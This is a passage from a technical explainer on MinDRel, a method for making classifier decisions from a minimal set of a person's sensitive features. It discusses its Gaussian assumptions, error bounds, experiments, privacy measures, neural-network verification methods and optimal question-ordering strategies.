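and the feature with the largest reduction also has the lowest expected entropy. To see why, compare an answer that reduces the variance by 0.10 with one that reduces it by 0.06. The larger reduction has the same effect on the label probabilities as the smaller one followed by another answer worth 0.04, and an extra answer never raises the average entropy.

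The covariance and variance in this formula depend on which features the person has revealed, not on the values of those features. So, under the Gaussian assumption, MinDRel collects features from everyone in the same order, and people differ only in how soon it stops. (In practice, the 100 random draws can change the order when two features score nearly the same.) The definition allows two people's smallest core feature sets to have no feature in common, but MinDRel starts with the same feature for both. An operator could compute the order once, in advance, without the random draws.

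If the features are independent, the reduction is $\theta_j^2\operatorname{Var}(X_j)$, so the rule favours features that have a large weight and vary a lot between people. If they are correlated, the rule can choose a feature with zero weight. Suppose the loan model has a third sensitive input, savings, with a weight of zero. Location and income are again independent with a variance of 0.25, and savings equal half the difference between income and location, plus a little independent noise with a variance of 0.025. Revealing location or income removes half of the variance in the score, while revealing savings removes five sixths of it, so MinDRel asks for savings first. If a bank had set this weight to zero to keep savings out of its decisions, the shortened procedure would still use them.

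### How often the label differs from the full model's

At $\delta=0$, MinDRel is guaranteed to give each person whose features lie within the limits the same label as the full model, whatever the distribution of the features. Accuracy therefore cannot change.

At $\delta$ above 0 the guarantee is an average over people. Suppose MinDRel runs on a person drawn at random from the assumed distribution, and the run ends with the set $r$ revealed, with values $v$. Each choice along the way depended only on values that the person had already revealed, and on random draws that have nothing to do with the person. The fact that the run ended at this point therefore gives no information about the withheld values beyond what $v$ already gives. So among all the people whose runs end at this point, the full model disagrees with the representative label for at most a fraction $\delta$, by the definition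 of a core feature set. Averaging over all possible end points gives

$$\Pr\big(f(X)\neq\tilde y\big)=\sum_{(r,v)}\Pr(\text{end at }(r,v))\;\Pr\big(f(X)\neq\tilde y\mid X_r=v\big)\ \le\ \delta ,$$

with an integral in place of the sum when the features are continuous.

The actual rate should usually be below $\delta$, because many runs end with the label's probability well above the required level, and people who reveal everything never get a different label. But the bound assumes that the conditional distribution is right. If the Gaussian estimate overstates the probability of the label by up to 0.03, the bound rises to $\delta+0.03$.

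The argument fails if the search uses withheld values to choose a set. Suppose a form has 101 independent yes-or-no questions, with both answers equally likely, and the classifier outputs whichever answer is more common. Given 13 "no" answers, the classifier outputs "yes" only if at least 51 of the remaining 88 answers are "yes", which has a probability of about 0.08. Any 13 "no" answers are therefore a core feature set for "no" at $\delta=0.1$, and by symmetry any 13 "yes" answers are one for "yes". Nearly everyone gives at least 13 of each answer, so a search that uses the whole form can find a core feature set for either label. If it always picked 13 answers from the less common side, it would output the wrong label for almost everyone, even though every set it used would meet the definition.

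The figure of 0.08 comes from treating the other 88 answers as random. That is reasonable if the search chose its questions without seeing any answers in advance. If it picked 13 answers because they were "no", the choice depends on the whole form, and the calculation no longer describes the people for whom the search made that choice.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) identifies a similar weakness in explanation methods that train one model to select features and another to predict the label from the selection. The selecting model receives the full input, so it can predict the label itself and encode it in the choice of features. The paper proves that, for labels without noise, selecting at most one feature per input is enough to encode the label.

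The "optimal" baseline in Tran and Fioretto's experiments also reads every value, but it avoids the problem because it accepts only pure sets.

### The 2023 experiments

Tran and Fioretto tested MinDRel on six tabular datasets.

| Dataset | Features | What the classifier predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 16 | whether a customer will take out a term deposit |
| Adult income | 40 | whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year |
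| Credit card | 22 | whether a customer will default |
| Car insurance | 16 | whether a customer has made a claim |
| Customer segmentation | 9 | which of four groups a customer belongs to |
| Fetal health | about 21 | normal, suspect or pathological |

They trained each classifier on 70% of the records and tested it on the rest. In the main experiments, between two and five features were sensitive. For each number of sensitive features, they picked which ones were sensitive at random 100 times, treated the others as public, and averaged the results.

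The experiments compare MinDRel with two baselines and two simpler versions of itself. The all-features baseline is the ordinary classifier, which requires every sensitive feature. The optimal baseline exhaustively searches for the smallest pure set. The two simpler versions use the same stopping tests as MinDRel, but one collects features in order of the size of their weights and the other collects them in random order.

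With logistic regression and $\delta=0$, users had to reveal at most half of their sensitive features. At $\delta=0.1$, the share fell to as little as 5%. Choosing features by expected entropy required substantially fewer disclosures than choosing them by weight or at random. In a separate test on the Bank data with seven sensitive features, most users needed to reveal fewer than two when $\delta$ was above 0. Tran and Fioretto saw similar trends with more sensitive features, although they left out the optimal baseline because it takes exponential time. With more than 15 sensitive features, MinDRel could take slightly over a second per user.

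According to the paper's abstract, people may be able to report as little as 10% of their information. This means 10% of the sensitive features, in addition to all the public ones. With five sensitive features, the classifier starts with 11 of the 16 features in the Bank data and 35 of the 40 in the Adult income data. Some of these public features are probably correlated with the sensitive ones, which further reduces the uncertainty. The results are therefore more informative about a company that adds a few questions to a detailed customer file than about one that starts with an empty form.

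### Accuracy and agreement

Tran and Fioretto report that accuracy fell by at most 0.002% at $\delta=0.1$. (The number may be a fraction with a percent sign added by mistake. The Adult income data have about 50,000 records, so 0.002% of the test set is less than one person.) They measured accuracy by comparing MinDRel's labels with the true outcomes, such as whether a customer defaulted. A core feature set, however, is defined by agreement with the full model, and accuracy can stay almost the same even when MinDRel and the full model disagree fairly often.

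The people whose label changes tend to have full scores close to 0, where the full model is often wrong. Suppose the labels differ for 5% of people, and the full model is right for 55% of them. Because there are only two labels, MinDRel is right for the other 45%, so overall accuracy falls by half a percentage point. This is a minor loss for the bank, but one applicant in twenty gets a different decision because the bank did not ask for every feature.

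Agreement would be easy to measure, since the test data contain all the sensitive values. Measuring it would show whether the true disagreement rate stays below $\delta$, and so whether the Gaussian assumption is good enough for the guarantee. At $\delta=0$, accuracy cannot distinguish the methods for a two-label linear classifier, because every version of MinDRel and both baselines must output the same label for each person and can differ only in the number of disclosures.

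### The Gaussian assumption in practice

Some features in these datasets, such as marital status, do not follow a normal distribution. Tran and Fioretto therefore compared the Gaussian formulas with Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over their weights and can represent more complicated relationships between features. This approach needs a separate network for every possible set of withheld features, or 32 networks for five sensitive features, while the Gaussian version needs only 32 matrix inversions. The inference times below are for the whole test set at $\delta=0$.

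| Time in minutes | Bank | Adult income | Credit card | Car insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, Bayesian networks | 204 | 375 | 125 | 90 |
| Training, Gaussian | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Inference, Bayesian networks | 40 | 254 | 220 | 34 |
| Inference, Gaussian | 15 | 78 | 66 | 9 |

The Gaussian version was about three to four times as fast at inference, and its training time was negligible. Tran and Fioretto found no significant difference in accuracy or in the share of features revealed, and used the Gaussian version for their other experiments. The similar results are good evidence that the simpler model uses about as many features as the more flexible one, but weaker evidence that the stated probabilities are right, because neither accuracy nor the share of features revealed compares the predicted rate of disagreement with the real one.

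### More than two labels

With several labels, a linear classifier computes a score for each label and outputs the highest-scoring one. The range test still works in principle, since the difference between two linear scores is also linear. A label is certain if its score stays above every other label's score for all permitted values of the withheld features.

For $\delta$ above 0 there is no simple formula like $\Phi(m/s)$, so MinDRel must use the random sampling from the previous section. On the customer and fetal-health data, Tran and Fioretto found that MinDRel again reduced the number of disclosures while keeping accuracy comparable to the baselines.

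Sampling adds its own error. The paper gives 100 draws as the general setting for its sampling methods. If the stopping test used the same number, a set whose label had a true probability of 0.87 would pass the test for $\delta=0.1$ more than a fifth of the time. MinDRel repeats the test after every answer, so it has several chances to stop too early. More draws would fix this with little extra computation.

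With more than two labels, the order in which to ask for features is also no longer fixed. One feature may help to separate labels 1 and 2 while another separates labels 2 and 3, and which is more useful can depend on the values revealed so far.

### Whether fewer features means more privacy

Tran and Fioretto call their measure of privacy "data leakage" and define it in two ways. In the main text, it is the percentage of sensitive features that users reveal unnecessarily. In the appendix, which describes what the experiments measured, it is the percentage of sensitive features that users have to provide. Both definitions count features, treating each as equally private and unrelated to the others.

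*SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning co-written by Fioretto, calls the number of features a "naïve measure" of privacy risk because it ignores correlations. Under the formulas that MinDRel uses, if income and location have a correlation of 0.9, revealing location removes 81% of the variance of income. The count is then one feature out of two, although the bank can also estimate income fairly well.

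MinDRel may even make this worse, because it favors features that are highly informative about the withheld part of the score. In the savings example, one answer out of three can be enough, which counts as 33% leakage. But knowing savings also removes about 42% of the variance in each of income and location, which the person has nominally kept private.

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, tested how closely the amount of data kept corresponds to privacy. MinDRel's two authors also worked on this paper. The team deleted individual entries from a training dataset while trying to preserve the accuracy of a model trained on the rest. On records of bank customers, they could delete more than 80% of the entries with a 2% drop in accuracy. They then ran two attacks on the reduced datasets. A reconstruction attack filled in the deleted entries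 with the conditional mean of a normal distribution, the same calculation that MinDRel uses. A re-identification attack tried to match each person to their reduced record.

On a dataset of handwritten digits, re-identification risk stayed close to its maximum for most methods even with only about 20% of the data left. Reconstruction risk also remained significant in both datasets at the smallest sizes. Deleting most of the data can therefore leave much of the risk in place. These results don't measure MinDRel's privacy risk, though, because the re-identification attacker had the complete original records to match against, which is close to a worst case, and because a stolen training set is a different situation from a customer answering a few questions.

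Shaowang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Data Minimization for Machine Learning over Internet-of-Things Data Streams*, studied the data that a trained model receives when it makes predictions. This is closer to MinDRel's setting, although they chose one set of features for all users. They measured identifiability, the accuracy of a second model that predicts which user the data came from. In one task, the model detected attacks in network traffic, and groups of internet addresses stood in for users. With five features, the detector was 99.91% accurate and identifiability was 77.98%. With one feature, accuracy was still 99.05%, and identifiability fell to 69.81%.

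The number of features fell by 80%, but identifiability fell by only about a tenth. This comparison somewhat overstates the remaining risk, since no choice of features brought identifiability below 60.60%, presumably because a few address groups account for much of the traffic. The cut removed about half of the identifiability above that minimum. A different single feature gave the minimum, with 95.15% accuracy, so two sets of the same size can carry quite different risks.

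One remedy is to consider privacy when choosing features. Ganesh and colleagues penalized each feature based on how many different values it takes, since rare values make people easier to identify. On the digits data, this cut the re-identification risk by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. MinDRel could subtract a similar penalty from $F(X_j)$. The guarantee would still hold, because the penalty does not depend on any withheld value.

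Staab and colleagues suggest that methods which acquire features one at a time could also vary how precisely each feature is requested. In the loan example, user B reveals a location of exactly 1.0, but the bank only needs to know that it is above −0.8 to be certain of the rejection.

If the whole search ran on the person's own phone, which has all the values, the phone could send the bank only a small pure set. The label would be correct, but the choice of set could reveal extra information. For a person with B's Job value, location alone is enough if it is above −0.8, and income alone is enough if it is below 0.8. Suppose the phone sends location whenever that is enough, and otherwise sends income if that is enough. A bank that receives only an income can then infer that the location is −0.8 or lower. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning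 Predictions* (2024) calls this "feature leakage", meaning that the selection encodes information about the values of features outside it. MinDRel's questions do not leak information this way, because they depend only on answers the bank already has.

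## Neural networks: local approximation, sampling and formal verification

A neural network computes its score in layers. Each unit in a hidden layer (a layer between the features and the score) takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it. Most networks then apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The effect of one feature on the score can therefore depend on the values of the others. For example, income might matter only for applicants whose debts are above a certain level.

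This invalidates both calculations that make MinDRel fast for logistic regression. Normally distributed features no longer produce a normally distributed score, and adding up the weights of the withheld features no longer gives the highest and lowest possible scores. Tran and Fioretto replace both calculations with approximations and keep the rest of the procedure. They treat the network as if it were linear to choose the next feature and to test a set when $\delta$ is above 0. They test for a pure set by running the network on a large random sample.

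### Treating the network as linear

The Gaussian formulas for logistic regression give a mean $\mu_{U\mid R}$ and a covariance $\Sigma_{U\mid R}$ for the withheld features. MinDRel runs the network once with every withheld feature at its mean, and computes the gradient $g$ there, which lists how steeply the score rises with each withheld feature. A first-order Taylor approximation then replaces the network with its tangent at that point:

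$$\tilde f(X_U,x_R)\ \approx\ \tilde f(\mu_{U\mid R},x_R)+g^{\top}(X_U-\mu_{U\mid R}).$$

The right-hand side is linear in normal variables, so it has a normal distribution with mean $m=\tilde f(\mu_{U\mid R},x_R)$ and variance $s^2=g^{\top}\Sigma_{U\mid R}\,g$. The estimated probability of label 1 is $\Phi(m/s)$, which determines the stopping test and the entropies, as before. For a linear model, $g$ is the weight vector and the formula is exact.

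In a network, though, the gradient depends on the point where MinDRel computes it, and that point depends on the values a person has already revealed. The order of the questions is therefore no longer the same for everyone. Even the first question can differ, because people start with different public values.

A ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, and the tangent is exact on the piece that contains the mean. It goes wrong when many of the possible completions (ways to fill in the withheld values) lie on other pieces. Suppose a network has one withheld feature $x$ with a standard normal distribution, and its score is

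$$\text{ReLU}(x-0.5)-0.1 .$$

At the mean, $x=0$, the ReLU receives −0.5 and outputs 0, so the score is −0.1 and the gradient is 0. This makes the estimated variance 0, so with this test MinDRel treats label 0 as certain, however small $\delta$ is. But the score is at least 0 whenever $x$ is at least 0.6, which has probability 0.274. The full network would therefore give label 1 to more than a quarter of the people who get label 0 without answering a question.

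The tangent can also overstate the uncertainty. If the score is $\text{ReLU}(x)+0.1$ and $x$ has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, the label is always 1, because the score never falls below 0.1. But the tangent at the mean is $x+0.1$, which is negative when $x<-0.1$, so MinDRel estimates the probability of label 1 as 0.73 and requests a feature that can't change the prediction.

The same error affects the choice of the next feature. In the example with $\text{ReLU}(x-0.5)$, suppose the person also withholds a second, independent feature that the network ignores. The tangent at $x=0$ stays flat whatever that feature's value, so MinDRel calculates an expected entropy of 0 after asking for it, although 0.85 bits would really remain. MinDRel also calculates 0 for $x$, correctly, because knowing $x$ removes all uncertainty, so the two features tie.

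These errors should shrink during a run, because each answer narrows the range of likely completions, so more of them fall on the same flat piece as the mean. The approximation is least reliable before the first question, when stopping would avoid the most disclosure.

### Features that only help together

Even with exact entropies, MinDRel could still make poor choices, because it compares features one at a time. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair bits and the label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This function is called the exclusive-or. A linear classifier can't compute it, but two ReLUs are enough:

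$$\text{ReLU}(X_1+X_2)-2\,\text{ReLU}(X_1+X_2-1)-0.5 .$$

With nothing revealed, the label has 1 bit of entropy. Revealing either feature alone leaves it at 1 bit, since the other one still decides the label, and revealing both brings it to 0. So each feature alone looks as useless as one the network ignores.

If a form contains these two features and ten irrelevant ones, all twelve tie, so MinDRel picks at random. Once it picks $X_1$ or $X_2$, the other is decisive and MinDRel requests it next. On average, it requests 5.3 features when two would have been enough. Adding a weakly informative feature makes this worse. For example, a feature that matches the label 60% of the time has an expected entropy of 0.97 bits, so MinDRel requests it first and still needs $X_1$ and $X_2$ afterwards.

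Logistic regression doesn't have this problem under the Gaussian assumption, because if neither of two features is correlated with the score, the pair carries no information about the score either. For a network, MinDRel could score pairs of features as well as single ones. This is practical for twelve features, which have 66 pairs, but it would still fail in the same way if the label depended on whether three bits have an odd sum.

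### What a random sample can prove

To test whether a set is pure, MinDRel draws 100,000 completions from the conditional normal distribution, runs the network on each one, and accepts the set if every label is the same. Tran and Fioretto acknowledge that passing this test does not guarantee that the set is pure, and that a larger sample makes the test more reliable.

If a fraction $p$ of completions have a different label, a sample of $N$ misses all of them with probability $(1-p)^N$, which for $N=100{,}000$ falls to 5% at $p\approx 0.00003$. A unanimous sample of that size therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most about 0.00003, or one in 33,000. The revealed features are very probably a core feature set at $\delta=0.00003$, but the sample can't establish that they are a pure set, which allows no exceptions.

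Suppose an applicant in the loan model from the first section has a Job value of −0.999, and location and income are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The bank would approve her only if income minus location were at least 1.998, which has a probability of one in two million. The range test for linear models detects this region and reports that the empty set is not pure, but a sample of 100,000 from the same distribution misses it 95% of the time.

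An error of one in two million is harmless for most purposes. The assumed distribution is a bigger concern, because the test can only find completions that are reasonably likely under it. If the Gaussian model gives a combination of values a probability of one in a billion, but one real applicant in a hundred has it, even a very large sample will miss those applicants.

When $\delta$ is above 0, sampling could replace the tangent altogether. The bank would run random completions through the network and count the labels, which in the ReLU example would give label 1 about 27% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples this takes. With $n$ independent samples, the observed share of a label differs from its true probability by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most

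$$2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating the leading label's share to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about $n = 18{,}500$ samples. To allow for that error, the bank should accept a set at $\delta=0.1$ only if the estimated share is at least 0.91. Estimating it to within 0.001 would take a hundred times as many samples. A network with a few dozen units can do 18,500 runs quickly, so there is little reason to prefer the tangent for the stopping test. Choosing the next feature takes more computation because it needs a separate estimate for each possible value of each feature.

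These figures are for checking one set, but MinDRel checks a new set after every answer. With five sensitive features there can be five checks (the full set needs none), and the simplest correction divides the allowed 5% chance of error equally among them. At 1% each, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 26,500 samples per check, and a unanimous sample of 100,000 bounds the failure probability at 0.000046 instead of 0.00003. The required number of samples grows slowly with the number of checks. A bank that wants 95% confidence in all the checks for 10,000 applicants at once needs about 72,500 per check. Each check also needs fresh samples, because a set chosen for doing well on one sample tends to look better on that sample than it really is.

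### MinDRel's results on networks

Tran and Fioretto tested this version on networks with two hidden layers of ten ReLUs each, using the same datasets and baselines as for logistic regression. At $\delta=0$, users disclosed less than half of their sensitive features, and in the best case 90% fewer than the full model requires. With $\delta$ up to 0.1, that share fell to 5%. Choosing features by expected entropy again disclosed much less than choosing them by importance or at random, so the tangent is evidently accurate enough to rank features usefully in these datasets.

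The paper gives two figures for the resulting loss of accuracy. In the main text, the largest difference for $\delta$ up to 0.1 is 0.005%, while the appendix reports a loss of up to 2%. Both figures may be right, because Tran and Fioretto discuss only the Bank data in the main text of the published version, while the appendix covers four two-label datasets, and another of these may have lost more accuracy. The larger figure is the safer guide. A 2% loss also means that at least one person in fifty got a different label from the one the full network would have given.

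Unlike logistic regression, a network can lose accuracy even at $\delta=0$, and Tran and Fioretto report a minimal loss there. The number of samples can't explain a noticeable loss, because a set that passes the test is very unlikely to fail more than a few times in 100,000 under the assumed distribution. A more likely cause is that real people have combinations of values that the normal distribution rarely produces. The "optimal" baseline searches for the smallest pure set, but there is no exact test for networks, so it presumably uses the same sampled test and may return some sets that aren't pure.

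### Proving that a set is pure

Tran and Fioretto leave provable core feature sets for non-linear classifiers to future work. Explainability researchers can already find provable pure sets with a neural-network verifier. The verifier takes a network and a range for each input, and either proves that the label stays the same throughout those ranges or returns a counterexample.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure, which starts with every feature fixed at its actual value and goes through the features one by one. For each, a verifier checks whether the label would stay the same if that feature and all those dropped so far could vary. If so, the procedure drops the feature; otherwise it keeps it. The result is subset-minimal, though not always the smallest set possible.

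A verifier can begin by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network whose three input features lie between 0 and 1. For the input (0, 1, 1), it predicts class 2, with a score of 46 against 15 for class 1. If only feature 1 varies, a hidden unit with weights of 2, 2 and 1 ranges from 3 to 5. Doing the same for every unit gives final ranges of 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. These ranges don't overlap, so fixing features 2 and 3 guarantees class 2.

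Ranges calculated this way can be wider than the true ones, so an overlap doesn't show whether the prediction can change. An exact verifier then splits the problem into cases, for example one where a particular ReLU outputs 0 and one where it doesn't, and bounds each case separately. The number of cases can double with every ReLU, and the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves all instances quickly. The procedure must solve one such problem for every feature.

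Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation by running most of the queries on a smaller network. They merge units that behave alike and add a range to the next layer that covers the resulting error, so the small network's output range always contains the original network's output. If a set guarantees the label on the small network, it also does so on the original. If the small network doesn't guarantee the label, the algorithm runs the counterexample through the original network. If the label changes there, the feature being tested has to stay in the set. Otherwise, the algorithm restores some of the merged units and tries again. It starts with 10% of the units, adds 10% at a time, and returns the same set as the standard procedure.

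The experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and road signs (GTSRB). The set sizes in the table are averages at the time limit, and the last two rows give the average time with no time limit.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 7 layers of 200 units | 2 convolutional, then 128 and 64 units | 2 convolutional, then 128 units |
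| Pixels in the image | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Time limit, seconds | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Pixels kept, standard procedure | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Pixels kept, with merging | 204 | 308 | 231 |
| Full time in seconds, standard | 208 | 1,838 | 23,504 |
| Full time in seconds, with merging | 122 | 1,181 | 10,235 |

(A convolutional layer applies the same small pattern detector all over the image.) Merging cut the time by 36% to 56%, but one road sign still took almost three hours. Bassan and colleagues also checked sets from two faster sampling methods, Anchors and SIS, and at most 25% of those sets guaranteed the label.

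These guarantees are much narrower than purity, which requires the label to stay the same for every permitted value of the withheld features. Here the withheld pixels could change by only 0.01 from their actual values, or 0.001 for CIFAR-10, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1. Such a guarantee is also no use for disclosure, because the bank would need the withheld values to know which small changes to allow. The same verifiers accept wider ranges, but the bounds become looser and the proofs harder.

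### How far verification scales

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) tested networks of very different sizes on MNIST. Its algorithm, FaVeX, tries to drop pixels in groups and switches to single pixels when that stops working. It also reuses work from one query to the next. It starts each search for a counterexample from the completion that came closest to changing the label last time, and varies only the pixels it has just released.

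| Network | ReLUs | Allowed change | Pixels kept | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers of 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 2 hidden layers of 50 | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| 3-layer convolutional | about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| 7-layer convolutional | about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

(The ReLU counts for the convolutional networks are for slightly larger colour images, and the last row averages only three images.)

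On the two larger networks, the verifier often reached its limit of 60 seconds per query. The usual rule is to keep a feature when this happens. With that rule, the procedure took 45 minutes per image on the three-layer network and kept 248 pixels, without finding a counterexample for any of them. The set was still sufficient, but it was impossible to tell how many of its pixels mattered.

De Palma and colleagues instead put such pixels in a separate "unknown" group and let them vary in later queries. This makes counterexamples easier to find, so the verifier spends less time on queries it can't settle. On the three-layer network, the time fell to 10 minutes. FaVeX kept 255 pixels, of which 160 had a counterexample and 95 were unknown. This is slightly more pixels than before, because letting more pixels vary makes it harder to prove that the next one is safe to drop.

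The smallest network in the table has the same hidden layers as the ones in Tran and Fioretto's experiments. Checking its 784 pixels one by one took 183 seconds, or about a quarter of a second per query. MinDRel would need far fewer queries, at most one after each answer, and with five sensitive features at most five inputs would vary. Their ranges would be wider, from −1 to 1, but a network with 20 ReLUs has at most about a million on/off combinations, and the score is linear within each, so an exact answer is feasible even in the worst case. For networks this small, a bank could probably replace the sampled test with a proof. At $\delta=0$, everyone whose features lie within the limits would then get the full network's label, as with logistic regression.

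A faster alternative for larger networks is to settle for bounds that are easy to compute. Dropping several features at once is risky if the verifier has only approved each one separately. If a network outputs 1 when at least one of two features is 1, and both are 1, either can vary without changing the label, but not both. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, get around this by adding up the features' effects. For each rival label $i$, they compute a linear function that is never below the rival's lead over the predicted label, anywhere in the permitted range. A group $A$ of features can then vary together if

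$$b_i+\sum_{j\in A}c_{ij}\ \le\ 0\qquad\text{for every rival } i,$$

where $b_i$ is the bound at the actual input and $c_{ij}$ is the most that feature $j$ can add to it.

This is the range test for logistic regression, applied to a linear bound on the network. MinDRel's tangent is also linear, but it can lie above or below the true score. In the example with $\text{ReLU}(x-0.5)-0.1$, the tangent at 0 is −0.1 for every $x$. A linear upper bound for $x$ between −1 and 1 is $0.25x+0.15$, which reaches 0.4 at $x=1$, so the range test would not declare label 0 certain.

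However, a loose bound keeps features that could have been dropped. On a road-sign network with two convolutional layers, FAME kept 322 features and took 7 seconds, while VeriX+, an earlier method that uses an exact verifier, kept 338 and took 185 seconds. On another road-sign network, FAME kept 333 features and VeriX+ kept 313. Boumazouza and colleagues also applied FAME to a residual network (a deeper design in which some connections skip layers) on CIFAR-10, where exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single pass dropped only about 6 of the 1,024 pixels. Recomputing the bounds after each batch raised this to 476 and took 32 minutes per image, although the paper gives a lower average of 241 for the complete procedure. At least half of the pixels therefore remained in the set, even though each colour value could change by only 2 steps out of 255.

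### Proofs for δ above 0

When $\delta$ is above 0, a core feature set may have counterexamples, so a verifier that looks for a single counterexample can't confirm it. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents an algorithm that computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability of an output for a given input distribution, and tightens them step by step. On several benchmarks, the algorithm cut solving times from tens of minutes to tens of seconds.

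The ReLU example shows how such bounds can settle whether a set is core. Suppose the possible values of $x$ are divided at 0.5 and 1. With probability 0.691, $x$ is below 0.5, where the score is −0.1 and the label is 0. With probability 0.159, $x$ is above 1, where the score is more than 0.4 and the label is 1. The part in between, with probability 0.150, is undecided. Label 1 therefore has a probability between 0.159 and 0.309, and label 0 has at most 0.841. Neither can reach 0.9, so the empty set is not a core feature set at $\delta=0.1$. These bounds don't settle the case $\delta=0.2$, so the algorithm would have to divide the middle part further. Dividing it at 0.75 raises the lower bound for label 1 to 0.227, which rules out $\delta=0.2$ as well.

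Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, this leaves no 5% chance of a wrong answer, though the proof still depends on the assumed distribution.

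## Independent yes-or-no features: how many questions are needed

A verifier can prove that the revealed features fix the label, but not that the bank needed to request all of them. Tran and Fioretto leave open how many more features MinDRel requests than the best possible procedure would. Researchers had been working on this question for decades in one simple case, where every sensitive feature is the answer to a yes-or-no question, the answers are independent, the classifier is linear with two labels, and $\delta$ is 0. Finding the best way to ask the questions in this case is called stochastic halfspace evaluation.

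### Testing components one by one

*Non-Adaptive Stochastic Score Classification and Explainable Halfspace Evaluation* (Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2023) describes the problem in terms of a system with $n$ components. Component $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and works with a known probability $p_i$, independently of the others. Testing it costs $c_i$ and shows whether it works. The goal is to find out, at the lowest expected cost, whether the total weight of the working components reaches a threshold. Testing stops once the untested components can no longer change the answer.

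Tran and Fioretto cite none of this work, and the link to core feature sets is inferred from comparing the two definitions. A component corresponds to a sensitive feature, a test to a request, and a working component to a "yes". The values of the public features only shift the threshold. If a weight is negative, the bank can count "no" answers instead. Every combination of answers has some chance of occurring, so testing can stop exactly when the revealed answers form a pure core feature set. MinDRel treats all features as equally private, so each request counts as 1, but a bank could count a question about health more heavily than one about a postcode.

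### An example with three questions

Suppose a classifier outputs label 1 when

$$2X_1+X_2+X_3\ \ge\ 2,$$

and each answer is 1 ("yes") or 0 ("no") with probability one half. A "yes" to question 1 settles the label at once. After a "no", the label is 1 only if both other answers are "yes". The table gives the number of questions each group of people has to answer, and the size of the smallest pure set for someone who can see all the answers.

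| Answers | Probability | Asking X₁ first | Asking X₂ first | Smallest pure set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| X₁ = 0, X₂ = 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | | 1.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

No strategy averages fewer than 1.75 questions. The figure of 1.5 is lower because of the people in the third row. Two answers are enough for each of them, those to questions 2 and 3 if $X_3$ is 1, and those to questions 1 and 3 if $X_3$ is 0. But the bank can find out which pair is enough only by asking question 3, and by then it has asked all three.

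Tran and Fioretto's "optimal" baseline corresponds to the 1.5 figure, which no questioner can be sure of matching. The best strategy can exceed this baseline by much more than a quarter of a question. Deshpande, Hellerstein and Kletenik mention a case where the difference grows without limit as the number of questions increases, in *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (2013). The label is 1 if at least one answer is "yes", and question $i$ gets a "yes" with probability $1/(i+1)$. With 1,000 questions, the smallest pure set has just under 2 features on average, because a single "yes" is usually enough. The best strategy needs about 7.5 questions on average to find a pure set. When MinDRel requests more features than the baseline, part of the excess may therefore be unavoidable.

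### How MinDRel compares with the best strategy

When all the answers are fair coin flips, asking about the largest weights first minimizes the average number of questions, according to results that Deshpande and colleagues cite. MinDRel uses the same order, because its Gaussian formulas rank independent features by squared weight times variance, and fair coin flips all have the same variance. For forms of this kind, MinDRel at $\delta=0$ therefore requests as few features on average as any procedure can, which settles Tran and Fioretto's question in this special case.

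This is no longer true when the probabilities differ. Suppose only 10% of people answer "yes" to question 1 in the three-question example. MinDRel still selects it first, because its squared weight times variance is 0.36, compared with 0.25 for each of the others. Starting with question 1 takes 2.35 questions on average, while starting with question 2 takes 2.25 if the bank follows a "yes" with question 3 and a "no" with question 1. Calculating the entropies exactly would still put question 1 first, since the expected entropy is 0.730 bits after question 1 and 0.731 after question 2.

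The Gaussian rule can also do far worse than this. Suppose a bank approves only applicants who answer "yes" to all of 51 questions. Fifty of the questions get a "yes" from 99% of people, and the other gets one from 0.5%. If the bank asks the unusual question first, it can reject nearly everyone after one answer, and it needs 1.2 questions on average. But the answer to that question has only half the variance of the others, so the Gaussian rule asks it last and needs about 40. Choosing questions by exact entropy would avoid this, because for an all-"yes" rule it always picks the question least likely to get a "yes", which is the optimal order. Tran and Fioretto's comparison with Bayesian neural networks found little difference in the share of features revealed, but a form with very lopsided answers could give a different result.

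### Strategies with a guarantee

For arbitrary weights and probabilities the problem is NP-hard, so no known method finds the best strategy quickly for every long form. Short forms are easier because they have few possible states. A form with five yes-or-no questions has only $3^5=243$, since each question is unasked, answered "yes" or answered "no". A program can start from the completed forms and work backwards to find the best next question for each state. With two to five sensitive features, as in Tran and Fioretto's main experiments, a bank with yes-or-no questions could use this exact strategy instead of a greedy rule.

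For longer forms, Deshpande and colleagues found a strategy that asks, on average, at most three times as many questions as the best possible strategy. It tracks how much weight is still missing for each label. In the three-question example, label 1 needs a "yes" weight of 2. Label 0 needs a "no" weight of 3, because that leaves at most 1 of the total weight of 4 for "yes". The product of the two missing weights starts at $2\times3=6$ and reaches 0 exactly when one label is certain.

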